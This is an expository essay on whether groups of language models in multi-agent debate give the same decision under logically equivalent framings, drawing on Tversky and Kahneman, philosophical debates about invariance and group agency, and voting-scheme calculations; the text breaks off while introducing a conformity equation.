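# Framing Invariance in the Collective Decisions of Language-Model Groups

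## Framing, ordering and anchoring effects, and how language models deliberate in groups

A framing effect is a change in a decision caused by describing the same problem differently. The standard demonstration is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) set out in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to combat it. Some students read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and others in terms of lives lost.

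| Description | Sure program | Risky program | Share choosing the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, so both groups chose between the same two programs, yet the majority preference reversed. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Decades later, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave 2,058 participants in the United States a version with a six-point scale. Participants again favoured the gamble more when the outcomes were described as deaths.

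Tversky and Kahneman explained the flip with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. The wording changes the reference point. Suppose, as a simplification, that saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n. In the first description, the sure program scores √200, about 14.1, and the gamble scores a third of √600, about 8.2. In the second, the sure program scores −√400, or −20, and the gamble scores two thirds of −√600, about −16.3, so the gamble scores higher. The full theory also distorts probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains, but the flip occurs without either. If people valued lives in proportion to their number, the two programs would tie under both descriptions.

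### Frames, orders and anchors

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of the options and outcomes, which depends partly on the wording. An experimenter can control only the wording, so for testing it is more useful to define a frame, or framing, more narrowly as one description of a decision problem. Two framings are equivalent if they state the same options, outcomes and probabilities in different words. A person, model or group has framing invariance if it gives the same decision, or the same distribution of decisions, under all equivalent framings.

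The clause about distributions is there because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. The same prompt, run twice, can produce two different decisions (resampling noise), and one mismatched pair of answers therefore proves very little. What an experimenter can estimate is the framing gap, the probability of choosing an option under one frame minus the probability of choosing it under another:

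gap = P(sure program | lives saved) − P(sure program | lives lost)

For the students in the 1981 study, this is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. Each student saw only one version, so the figure describes a population and doesn't show which students would have switched. With language models, an experimenter can put each version to a fresh copy of the same model hundreds of times, or rerun a whole group discussion from the start, and estimate both probabilities for the same decider.

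A gap of zero does not imply good judgment, since a decider that always takes the gamble also has a gap of zero. The disease problem also has no correct answer to score, because both programs save 200 people on average. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Convinced Whom?* that most evaluations of model groups measure whether discussion improves accuracy. However, a group could become more accurate at arithmetic without becoming less sensitive to rewording.

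Irrelevant changes include reordering as well as rewording. An order effect is a change in the decision that comes only from the order of options, messages or speakers. For example, a model might prefer the sure program when it is listed first and the gamble when the gamble is listed first. Toubia and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the labels and order of multiple-choice options can sway language models.

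An anchor is a number or an earlier answer that pulls later judgments towards itself without being good evidence. The classic experiment comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), also by Tversky and Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

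Old quiz questions can fail to test anchoring in language models. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer as a "digital twin" of each of their participants, with that person's other survey answers in the prompt. The twins' answers to the disease problem changed with its wording, and an anchor moved their estimates of the height of the tallest redwood tree. But when asked for the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct figure, 54, and the anchor had no effect, presumably because the model already knew the answer.

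Order effects and anchoring can overlap. In another experiment from 1974, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Only the order differed, so this is an order effect, but Tversky and Kahneman explained it as anchoring. On their account, the students multiplied the first few numbers and did not adjust far enough. The two effects can also overlap in a conversation, because whoever speaks first also supplies the first answer. In practice, they can be distinguished by what the experimenter changes, since swapping the speakers tests for an order effect and planting an arbitrary answer tests for anchoring.

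### How a group of models reaches a decision

In this field, an agent is a running copy of a language model with its own prompt and its own record of the conversation. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and may revise their own over one or more rounds. The procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). It runs as follows, with the ending that later work usually gives it.

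1. Each agent receives the question on its own and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The program that runs the debate pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. An aggregation rule turns the last answers into one group decision.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. They put little emphasis on the fourth step because they described the agents as converging on a common answer by themselves. The procedure that *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) presents as standard ends with a majority vote. Du and colleagues also wrote two versions of the request in step 3 to control how readily an agent gives up its own answer. One asks for an update "based off the opinion of other agents", and the other offers those opinions only "as additional advice".

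Multi-agent debate, as Du and colleagues use the term, can be confused with an earlier proposal, *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which AI systems argue in front of a human who judges between them. Multi-agent debate is more like a committee comparing notes, and needs neither a human nor opposing sides.

The protocol has changed little since. Batra and colleagues (October 2026) still use three copies of one model, and in every round after the first, each agent gets the question again, along with its own previous answer and those of the others. If the disease problem were run this way, the lives-saved wording would appear in every round. It would probably also appear in the other agents' arguments ("A saves 200 people for certain"), unless one of them had restated the problem.

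In the procedure above, all agents write at the same time; the main alternative is for them to take turns. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built both arrangements into *ChatEval*, a system in which a panel of models judges the quality of generated text. In the one-by-one mode, agents answer in a fixed order and each reads what the others have already written. In the simultaneous mode, all agents in a round work from the same record, a design they chose to cancel the influence of speaking order. A third mode adds a model that summarizes each round and puts the summary into every agent's record. ChatEval decides comparisons by majority vote and averages numerical scores, without requiring the agents to agree.

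When models speak in turn, only the first answers independently, because each later speaker has read all the earlier answers. If the first speaker goes along with the frame, every later speaker reads an argument for doing so before answering. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies, that early contributions can anchor later reasoning in this way, and add that researchers seldom control or report the order of speakers.

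Designers choose who makes the final decision separately from who speaks when. Instead of counting votes, they can appoint one model, often called a judge, to read the discussion and decide the result. Some designs give the judge the full transcript, and others give it only a summary. In a vote among three agents, two can outvote one that is swayed by the question's wording. A judge is a single model answering one long prompt, so any sensitivity it has to the wording of the question or the order of the messages directly affects the group's decision, even if the other agents reasoned well.

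Motger and colleagues counted how common these arrangements are across the 151 distinct designs in their studies, which date from 2023 to 2025. Agents work simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs, take turns in 42.4%, and mix the two in 8.0%. The agents decide collectively in 52.3%, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Of the 97 designs with an explicit decision rule, 46.4% use majority voting, the most common rule, and 20.6% require the agents to talk until they all agree. In 81.5% of the designs, at least some debates use the same underlying model for every agent.

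### What a group has to be compared with

Suppose a group of three agents has a framing gap of 0.50 on the disease problem. To tell whether the discussion caused the gap, an experimenter needs three comparisons, each of which removes a different part of what a debate adds.

The simplest baseline is a single answer from one model. A group amplifies the framing effect if its framing gap is larger than the single model's on the same question, and dampens it if the gap is smaller. To use invented figures, if the single model's gap is 0.50, a group with a gap of 0.70 amplifies the effect and a group with a gap of 0.20 dampens it.

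The experimenter next runs an independent vote, sampling several answers without any communication and taking the majority. If the majority of three such answers also produces a gap of 0.70, the amplification came from majority voting rather than discussion.

In the last comparison, a single model is given its own earlier answer and answers again without seeing any other model's. A model may change its answer merely because it is asked again, and every agent in a debate is asked at least twice.

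Du and colleagues had versions of all three in 2023. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts more finely. Five copies of GPT-4o answer a question separately. On questions where they disagree, each copy answers again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer: with no information about its peers, with only the peers' choices, and with the peers' choices and reasoning. Batra and colleagues use a similar but simpler control. They delete the other agents' responses from the message an agent would receive in the debate and run the same number of rounds.

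Both designs are meant to study accuracy and influence, but an experimenter could also run the same conditions once under each frame and compare the gaps.

### Two expectations

Discussion should arguably dampen framing effects. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman argued that people obey invariance when they can see that it applies. In one example, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is better, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 respondents the combined options, all 86 chose the better one.

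A group has more chances than a single agent to work out that two framings describe the same outcome. In the disease problem, if one agent writes that saving 200 people means letting 400 die, every other agent sees both descriptions in the next round. This fits the general premise of multi-agent debate, which *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) describes as disagreement bringing out errors that a single agent would miss. The argument holds only if some agent restates the problem this way and the others treat the restatement as a reason to think again rather than as one more opinion to count.

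Discussion might instead widen the group's gap, because the agents are usually copies of one model. They read the same wording and probably lean the same way at the start, so they may disagree too little for discussion to bring anything out. In the second round, most agents then see their peers agree with them for reasons stated in the language of the frame, and any agent that resisted the wording is outnumbered. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were rather "agreeable", and suspected that training on instructions or human feedback had made them so. If agents move towards their peers' answer because the peers hold it (conformity), or if pressure for agreement silences doubts across the whole group (groupthink), discussion spreads the frame's influence.

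A third possible outcome is that agents stick to the positions they have already taken, so discussion changes little in either direction. *12 Angry AI Agents* also raises this concern.

Psychologists had the same dispute about people. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed the evidence in *Bias in judgement* and concluded that there is no simple answer to whether individuals or groups are more biased. In their theoretical analysis, the answer depends on the size of the group, the amount and type of bias among its members, and above all the process that combines the members' judgments into one.

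## Must a rational group give the same answer under every equivalent description?

When a person's choice changes with the wording of a question, the usual conclusion is that the person reasoned badly. A committee whose choice changes this way may also have reasoned badly, but another possible explanation is that it was never a single decision-maker, only several members and a procedure for combining their votes. The argument for this second explanation has four steps.

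1. A rational agent chooses by its beliefs and aims about outcomes.
2. Equivalent framings describe the same outcomes.
3. So an agent with one point of view (a single set of beliefs and aims behind all its choices) chooses alike under both.
4. So a group whose choice changes with the wording lacks one point of view.

Step 1 does not specify what counts as an outcome. An agent that cares about keeping promises can count breaking one as part of the outcome. But the more an agent includes in outcomes, the fewer framings are equivalent. If the wording were part of the outcome, no two framings would be equivalent, so the argument would never apply.

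### Where the demand for invariance comes from

Economists usually assume invariance without mentioning it. Kenneth Arrow (1981) stated it explicitly in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, using the logicians' term, extensionality. His example was a consumer whose income doubles along with all prices. Someone with $100 who pays $2 for bread and $5 for cheese can afford the same baskets as someone with $200 who pays $4 and $10. Economists take it as an axiom that the shopper buys the same basket in both cases.

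In symbols, let O(d) be the options, outcomes and probabilities that a description d states, and let c(d) be the resulting choice (or the distribution of choices, if the decider is partly random). Extensionality is then the condition:

if O(d) = O(d′), then c(d) = c(d′)

A group gives the same answer under every equivalent description exactly when c(d) = f(O(d)) for some rule f, where c(d) is the group's answer under description d and O(d) is the content of that description. The condition doesn't otherwise restrict f, so even a bad rule can satisfy it.

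Arrow's evidence that people violate the condition came from a study of cancer treatments. One group of physicians read the chances of surviving surgery and radiation therapy at several stages, and 84% preferred surgery. Another group read the chances of dying at the same stages, and only 50% preferred surgery. A physician could convert one set of figures into the other by subtracting each from one. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that the difference in wording affected experienced physicians no less than clinic patients.

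Tversky and Kahneman held that invariance is about the last principle a theory of rational choice could give up. Other theorists had already dropped parts of the standard theory in response to counterexamples, and some had dropped transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C), but they had kept invariance. Tversky and Kahneman also proposed that two descriptions present the same problem if the decision-maker would see them as the same on reflection. A rational agent should then make the same choice under both, even without reflecting.

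A group could guarantee the same answer under equivalent descriptions by translating each one into a standard form before evaluating it. Human vision does something similar, which is why a white circle still looks round and white from an angle in dim light. People don't do this spontaneously with choices, but the designer of a model group could build it in. One agent would rewrite "200 people will be saved" as "200 people will live and 400 will die" before any other agent read the question. If it also turned "400 people will die" into that same text, the group would have framing invariance even if every other agent was still easily swayed by wording.

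### Does the choice of words carry information?

Two framings may describe the same outcomes and still give a listener different information, because the listener also learns which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore distinguished logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two framings are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

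Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had five black sides and one white one. When black came up three times, 83% of participants reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on their die, but only 36% did so if it was the common one. People tend to mention what is more frequent than they expected.

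A listener can use this habit and Bayes' rule to infer which colour was rare. Suppose the listener can't see the die, thinks both kinds equally likely, and hears "black three times out of six". The probability that black was the rare colour is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker instead says "white three times out of six", the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%, assuming that everyone who didn't mention black mentioned white. The two reports are logically equivalent, but the listener should draw different conclusions from them.

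Listeners seem to pick up such cues. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full, and follow-up questions suggested that participants had not guessed what the experiment was about. The cancer study can be read the same way. If doctors tend to speak of mortality when mortality is unusually high, a patient who becomes more cautious at the word is responding sensibly to evidence. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, calls such cues implicit testimony, which a rational agent should take into account.

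In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people who read others well are especially prone to a framing effect, which suggests that such effects are not simply bad reasoning. In two experiments with 1,593 participants in all, people read that one group is as good as another at math. In the first experiment, some read that girls do as well as boys and others that boys do as well as girls. The second used groups with no stereotype about math, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. Swapping the groups leaves the sentence logically equivalent, but whichever group comes second becomes the standard of comparison. Participants who were better at inferring a writer's beliefs from such sentences were more likely to think the second group had more natural skill. The evidence is correlational, and Holmes and colleagues add that people sometimes notice an implied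 message and reject it.

For the disease problem, the case is much weaker. Sher and McKenzie showed people complete descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording of the sure program does leak the speaker's preference. But most participants described one outcome of the gamble in lives saved and the other in deaths, which the standard problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie concluded that they did not know how much leakage matters there. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, raises a more basic worry, that paired framings sometimes differ in meaning. For example, a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that reader's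 change of mind would not show whether they were rational.

This narrows the demand for invariance to framings that are information equivalent, as Sher and McKenzie propose. An experimenter could approximate information equivalence by choosing the wording with a coin toss and telling the group so. The wording would then reveal nothing about anyone's opinion, so leakage could no longer justify a framing gap.

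Discussion adds another complication because members also choose words for one another. A member that writes "200 people will certainly be saved" may be revealing a preference or only copying the question. If three members copy it and a fourth treats each repetition as a separate recommendation, the fourth has counted one choice of words three times. Leakage might justify some response to the original wording, but it can't justify counting that wording more than once.

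### Can it be rational to let the wording matter?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez attacks the demand for invariance more directly in *Against extensionality* (2022). He holds that an agent can know that two descriptions pick out the same outcome and still rationally value it differently under each. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, and prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will is murdering his daughter.

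Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone with truly cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever they choose, there is something they would rather have. Bermúdez accepts that this is irrational. He thinks Agamemnon's case is different, because people prefer outcomes as they conceive of them, and each way of conceiving an outcome brings out reasons that are almost impossible to see under the other. On this view, an agent that gives proper weight to every part of a complicated situation may well end up with quasi-cyclical preferences.

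Several philosophers reply that these examples don't show conflicting preferences. Lau argues in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only with other things equal, like a preference for coffee over tea that no longer holds when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Taking everything into account, he can still have one preference about what to do at this harbour. Fisher (2022) objects in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* that Agamemnon knows both descriptions fit the same outcome, which undermines the idea that his preferences concern only the outcome under a description.

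Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, starts from the premise that preferences guide action, so if Macbeth deliberately murders King Duncan, he does not prefer to spare him. His remorse may come from a conflicting wish or a later change of preference. Bermúdez argues that people can't always merge their reasons into one overall preference, because some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the frame. Dohrn replies that this would show only that such reasons play no part in preferences formed without a frame.

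Bermúdez's defence doesn't cover the standard experiments, and he doesn't mean it to. He notes that participants in those experiments typically fail to see that the options are equivalent and back-pedal when someone points it out. Agamemnon, by contrast, sees both descriptions at once and is torn between them. A group that reads only the lives-lost version of the disease problem has no such conflict unless a member restates the problem.

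Sher and McKenzie's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* offers what seems a better defence. The argument for invariance assumes that, for every pair of options, a rational agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Real values often conflict or are too coarse for this. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis, and the man might have had no settled ranking of the two. If neither option outranks the other and nothing else on offer outranks either, an agent can choose one under the first description and the other under the second without choosing badly.

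This may excuse some reversals in the disease problem, where neither program is plainly better, but not the choice of most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents, who took a pair of gambles that was worse by any standard than the pair they rejected. An experimenter looking for framing effects that this defence does not cover should use questions where one answer is clearly better.

### What a group needs to be an agent

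Real agents often violate invariance, even if ideal ones satisfy it. If the two groups of physicians in the cancer study were otherwise alike, the wording would have changed the preferences of at least 34% of physicians (0.84 − 0.50), and possibly more, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the difference. Nobody concludes from this that a third of physicians are not agents. It seems that a person can have one point of view and apply it badly, so a framing gap alone doesn't show that a group has no point of view.

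How much consistency a rational group needs depends on what counts as an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit require fairly little in *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both to make the world match the way it should be. A simple robot that sets toppled objects upright can qualify. A group qualifies if its organization gives it attitudes of its own that are, for the most part, consistent, responsive to evidence and effective in guiding its actions. List and Pettit allow for lapses, provided the system works under favourable conditions. A framing gap on one hard question would be a lapse, but we could not attribute stable aims to a group whose answers changed with the wording of every question.

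Carol Rovane argues in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) that an agent is committed to overall rational unity: it tries to resolve contradictions among its beliefs, rank its aims, and act on a judgment that takes everything into account. An agent extends as far as this commitment does, so several people can form one agent if they share a project that requires them to reason as one, and a single human being can contain more than one agent. An agent can have this kind of unity and still be inconsistent, as long as it treats the inconsistency as a fault to repair. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents were very surprised to learn what their choices added up to, as one would expect of people with that commitment.

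Many groups of language models never learn that they answered two equivalent descriptions differently. If an experimenter runs a discussion under the lives-saved wording and then starts it afresh under the lives-lost wording, neither run has any record of the other. A difference between them shows that the same models and procedure produce different decisions. It shows one agent contradicting itself only if the two runs count as the same agent, and they might be more like two committees that follow the same rulebook. To test Rovane's condition more directly, an experimenter could show both decisions to one continuing group and see whether it tries to reconcile them.

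### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A group's answer can also change between equivalent descriptions even when no member's does. Suppose three members rank three options, and no change in wording or order alters their rankings. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A and the third C > A > B. They take a majority vote between two of the options, and the winner faces the third in a second vote.

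| Agenda | First vote | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | A wins 2–1 | C beats A 2–1 | C |
| B against C, then A | B wins 2–1 | A beats B 2–1 | A |
| C against A, then B | C wins 2–1 | B beats C 2–1 | B |

Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the group votes on two options at a time, with the winner facing the next option, whichever option enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda picks the decision. The group then shows an order effect even though no member does. The cycle could also cost the group money. If the group holds C, a majority would pay a small fee to swap C for B, another would pay to swap B for A, and a third would pay to swap A for C. The group would have paid three fees and would still hold C.

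The members' good reasoning does not show that the group is rational here. Each member has a point of view, but the majority votes don't combine into a single point of view for the group. Bermúdez's defence fails too, since these preferences are truly cyclical. The defence from incomplete preferences depends on which votes count as the group's own ranking. If a majority is enough, then whichever option wins, the group ranks another above it. If the group ranks one option above another only when all three members agree, it has no ranking, and any of the three decisions is permissible.

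A related problem, central to List and Pettit's work, is that a group's answer can depend on how the question is asked. Suppose a group of three must approve a drug if and only if it is both effective and safe.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group votes two to one against approving the drug. But when it votes separately on whether the drug is effective and whether it is safe, the majority says yes to both, which commits the group to approval, even though each member's views are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats members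 equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

A group can restore consistency by letting its earlier answers bind its later ones, but its answers can then depend on the order of the questions. If the members vote on effectiveness and safety first, they must approve the drug. If they vote on approval first, they reject the drug, then find it effective, and must declare it unsafe, although two of the three think it is safe. The group could avoid this by changing how it is organized, without needing better members. It could always take the questions in the same order, whatever order the person asking prefers, or it could take a provisional vote, check the result against its earlier answers, and reopen the discussion if they conflict.

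### Swayed members, steady group

A group can also give the same answer under both wordings when some of its members do not. Suppose three members vote on the disease problem. The first chooses the sure program under the lives-saved wording and the gamble under the lives-lost wording, the second does the reverse, and the third always chooses the sure program. The sure program wins two to one under both wordings, so the group's framing gap is zero.

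Some people behave like members of the second type. Holmes and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, some participants who recognized that the slanted sentences were influencing their judgment moved against the slant, possibly to correct for it. A designer might get a similar mix in a model group by giving the agents different instructions.

The group's consistency depends on this mix of members. If a copy of the first member replaces the second, the group chooses the sure program by three votes to none under the lives-saved wording and the gamble by two votes to one under the other wording. The gap rises from zero to one. An experimenter could have predicted this change from the individual votes, but not from the final decisions alone.

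List and Pettit could accept such a group as an agent if the errors cancelled reliably, because they judge a group by how it performs as a whole. Many good instruments are designed so that their errors offset each other. Rovane's account is harder to satisfy, because nobody in the group noticed that the two descriptions were equivalent or tried to reconcile the answers. Testing the group on many unrelated questions could distinguish reliable cancellation from luck. Opposite errors could easily balance on one question, but would rarely balance on fifty unless something in the group's make-up kept them balanced.

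### A rule that always answers "no"

A rule that rejects every proposal has a framing gap of exactly zero on every question, even though it ignores the arguments. In the notation above, f is constant, so the description cannot affect the outcome. The rule must always leave things as they are, because a program that printed "no" every time would give an inconsistent answer to a reversed question such as "Should we leave things as they are?" A lottery passes the test too. If the three members with cyclical majorities drew lots, they would settle nothing as a group, but each option would have a one-third chance under every agenda.

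Invariance alone is therefore poor evidence of group agency, just as measured agreement is poor evidence of reliable judgment. A better test also changes the facts. If the sure program saves 20 people instead of 200 while the gamble stays the same, a group that cares about lives should become less willing to choose the sure program under either wording. The fixed rule and the lottery don't respond to this change. A group that responds to the number of lives but not to the wording is at least behaving as though it had aims concerning outcomes.

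A failure of invariance is stronger evidence, but only after the experimenter has excluded resampling noise, information conveyed by the wording, and options that the group has no reason to rank. Any framing effect that remains is evidence that the group lacks a single point of view on the question tested, under the procedure tested. It should probably also count for more against a new group than against a person. We have other reasons to think a person is one agent, such as continuous memory and projects that last for years, so a framing effect looks like a flaw in that agent. When a group of models forms to answer one question and then disbands, there is little evidence that it is one agent besides the coherence of its answers.

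If a group continues after a framing failure, the most telling evidence may be how it responds. Suppose the group sees that it chose the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other. If it recognizes that the two wordings are equivalent, settles on one answer and keeps to it when the same problem returns in new words, it is doing what Rovane asks of an agent. If it keeps switching answers and defends whichever one fits the wording it read last, the framing gap was more than a lapse.

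## How voting and conformity can enlarge or shrink a framing effect

A group's framing gap depends on how much the wording shifts each member's answer and how the group combines those answers into one decision. The combination rule can more than double the gap or nearly remove it, even if the members never communicate.

### Nine independent votes

Suppose nine copies of a model answer the disease problem separately, and each chooses the sure program with probability p. The group chooses it if at least five copies do. Exactly k copies choose it with probability C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9 − k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of nine. The probability that the group chooses the sure program is the sum of this expression from k = 5 to k = 9.

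A framing effect means that p differs between the two wordings. How the vote changes that difference depends on where the two values lie.

| One copy, under the two wordings | Gap | Majority of nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.98 and 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.02 |

A majority vote moves a probability away from one half and towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 lie on opposite sides of one half, so the vote widens the gap between them. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 both move close to 1, so the gap between them shrinks.

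To see exactly where growth turns into shrinkage, consider when one copy's vote matters. It decides the outcome only if the other eight copies split four to four. A small change in p therefore changes the group's probability by about nine times the chance of such a tie, or

multiplier = 9 × C(8, 4) × [p(1 − p)]^4 = 630 × [p(1 − p)]^4

At p = 0.5, the other eight voters tie 27% of the time, and the multiplier is about 2.5. At p = 0.9, they tie less than 0.5% of the time, and the multiplier is about 0.04. The multiplier equals 1 at roughly 0.28 and 0.72, so a small gap grows between those values and shrinks outside them. The gap between 0.60 and 0.80 grows slightly overall, because the part below 0.72 expands by more than the part above it shrinks.

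Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the sure program 72% of the time when outcomes were described as lives saved and 22% of the time when they were described as deaths. If nine such students voted without talking, their majority would choose it about 92% and 3% of the time. The gap would grow from 50 to 89 percentage points even though no student had influenced another.

Voting has this effect only because the members' answers vary. If each copy always gives the same answer to the same wording, p is either 0 or 1, all nine votes agree, and the group has the same gap as a single copy. The effect also depends on the scale, since voting shrinks the gap between 0.95 and 0.80 when it is measured in probabilities but widens it when it is measured in log-odds.

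### Other ways to combine the same answers

Kerr and colleagues generalized this analysis in their 1996 comparison of individuals and groups. They used the psychologist James Davis's social decision scheme, a table that lists every way the members' initial preferences can split and gives, for each split, the probability that the group chooses each option. Majority voting is one such table, but a discussion can follow a different one regardless of the group's official rules.

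Kerr and colleagues ran their calculations for groups of eleven and three. For groups of nine, their main schemes and an extreme version of one of them give the following framing gaps.

| How the group decides | Members at 0.60 and 0.40 | Members at 0.95 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts the answer of one member, picked at random | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The majority wins | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Every option with at least one supporter has an equal chance | 0.01 | 0.25 |
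| The sure program wins if anyone supports it | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Giving every supported option an equal chance of being chosen nearly erases the gap that majority voting enlarges, and it widens the one that majority voting almost removes. Researchers have seen real groups behave this way on only a few unusual tasks, but Kerr and colleagues mention suggestions that it may happen when members care little about their own preferences or are anxious to avoid conflict.

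The last row describes a group in which a single advocate is enough. Groups solving mathematics problems come close to this, because someone who has the right answer can often show the others why it is right. When one advocate can carry an option, the group is usually less sensitive to framing than its members, but not if hardly anyone thinks of that option. If each member proposes it with probability 0.10 under one wording and 0.02 under the other, the group chooses it with probability 0.61 and 0.17 respectively, so the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.45. Kerr and colleagues also point out that an argument has to convince members by their own standards, which may differ from the experimenter's. If the members share a mistaken idea of what makes an answer right, a lone advocate can persuade the group to accept a wrong one.

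For questions without a demonstrable answer, majority-like schemes have the most support in research on human groups. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a bias that raises jurors' conviction rate by ten percentage points. Majority rule makes juries more biased than individual jurors if the evidence is balanced and the rate rises from 45% to 55%, but less biased if the evidence is lopsided and the rate rises from 5% to 15%. With nine votes, the ten-point difference becomes 24 points in the balanced case and about half a point in the lopsided one. Two laboratories could therefore study the same bias in the same kind of group and reach opposite conclusions because one chose closer cases.

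A larger group usually strengthens a voting scheme's effect on the gap, whether the scheme enlarges or shrinks it. Three voters turn a gap of 0.20 (0.60 versus 0.40) into 0.30, and nine turn it into 0.47. Near the boundary between enlarging and shrinking, however, adding voters can change the direction. Around p = 0.75, three voters enlarge a small gap by a factor of about 1.13, while nine shrink it to 0.78 of its original size.

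Besides changing members' first preferences, the wording might change which arguments win. Kerr and colleagues found a possible case in a 1987 experiment by McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel, who asked groups of three to choose between safe and risky options. Among groups that started out divided and talked face to face, the cautious side won 10 of 13 discussions when the outcomes were gains, including five of the six in which it had only one member and would have lost a majority vote. When the outcomes were losses, the risky side won 8 of 10, including six of the eight in which it was likewise outnumbered two to one.

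The differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard, and with so few groups they could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a group can have a framing gap even when its members' first votes are the same under both wordings, because an argument that suits the frame is more persuasive. The pattern disappeared in groups that communicated through a computer network, perhaps because members found it harder to make their case. Language models also communicate in text, but they write long arguments easily, so it isn't clear which of the two conditions they resemble.

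### What happens when agents read one another's answers

A social decision scheme links the first answers to the final one and leaves out the rounds in between. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes those rounds with an equation that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disturbs it. For a choice between two options, the equation is

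m(t+1) = tanh[β(J · m(t) + h)]

- m(t) is the group's average answer in round t. If choosing the sure program counts as +1 and choosing the gamble as −1, an even split is m = 0, and a 75/25 split is m = 0.5. In general, the share choosing the sure program is (1 + m)/2.
- J is the strength of conformity, the pull of the other agents' answers on each agent.
- h is an agent's own lean. A positive h favours the sure program and a negative h favours the gamble.
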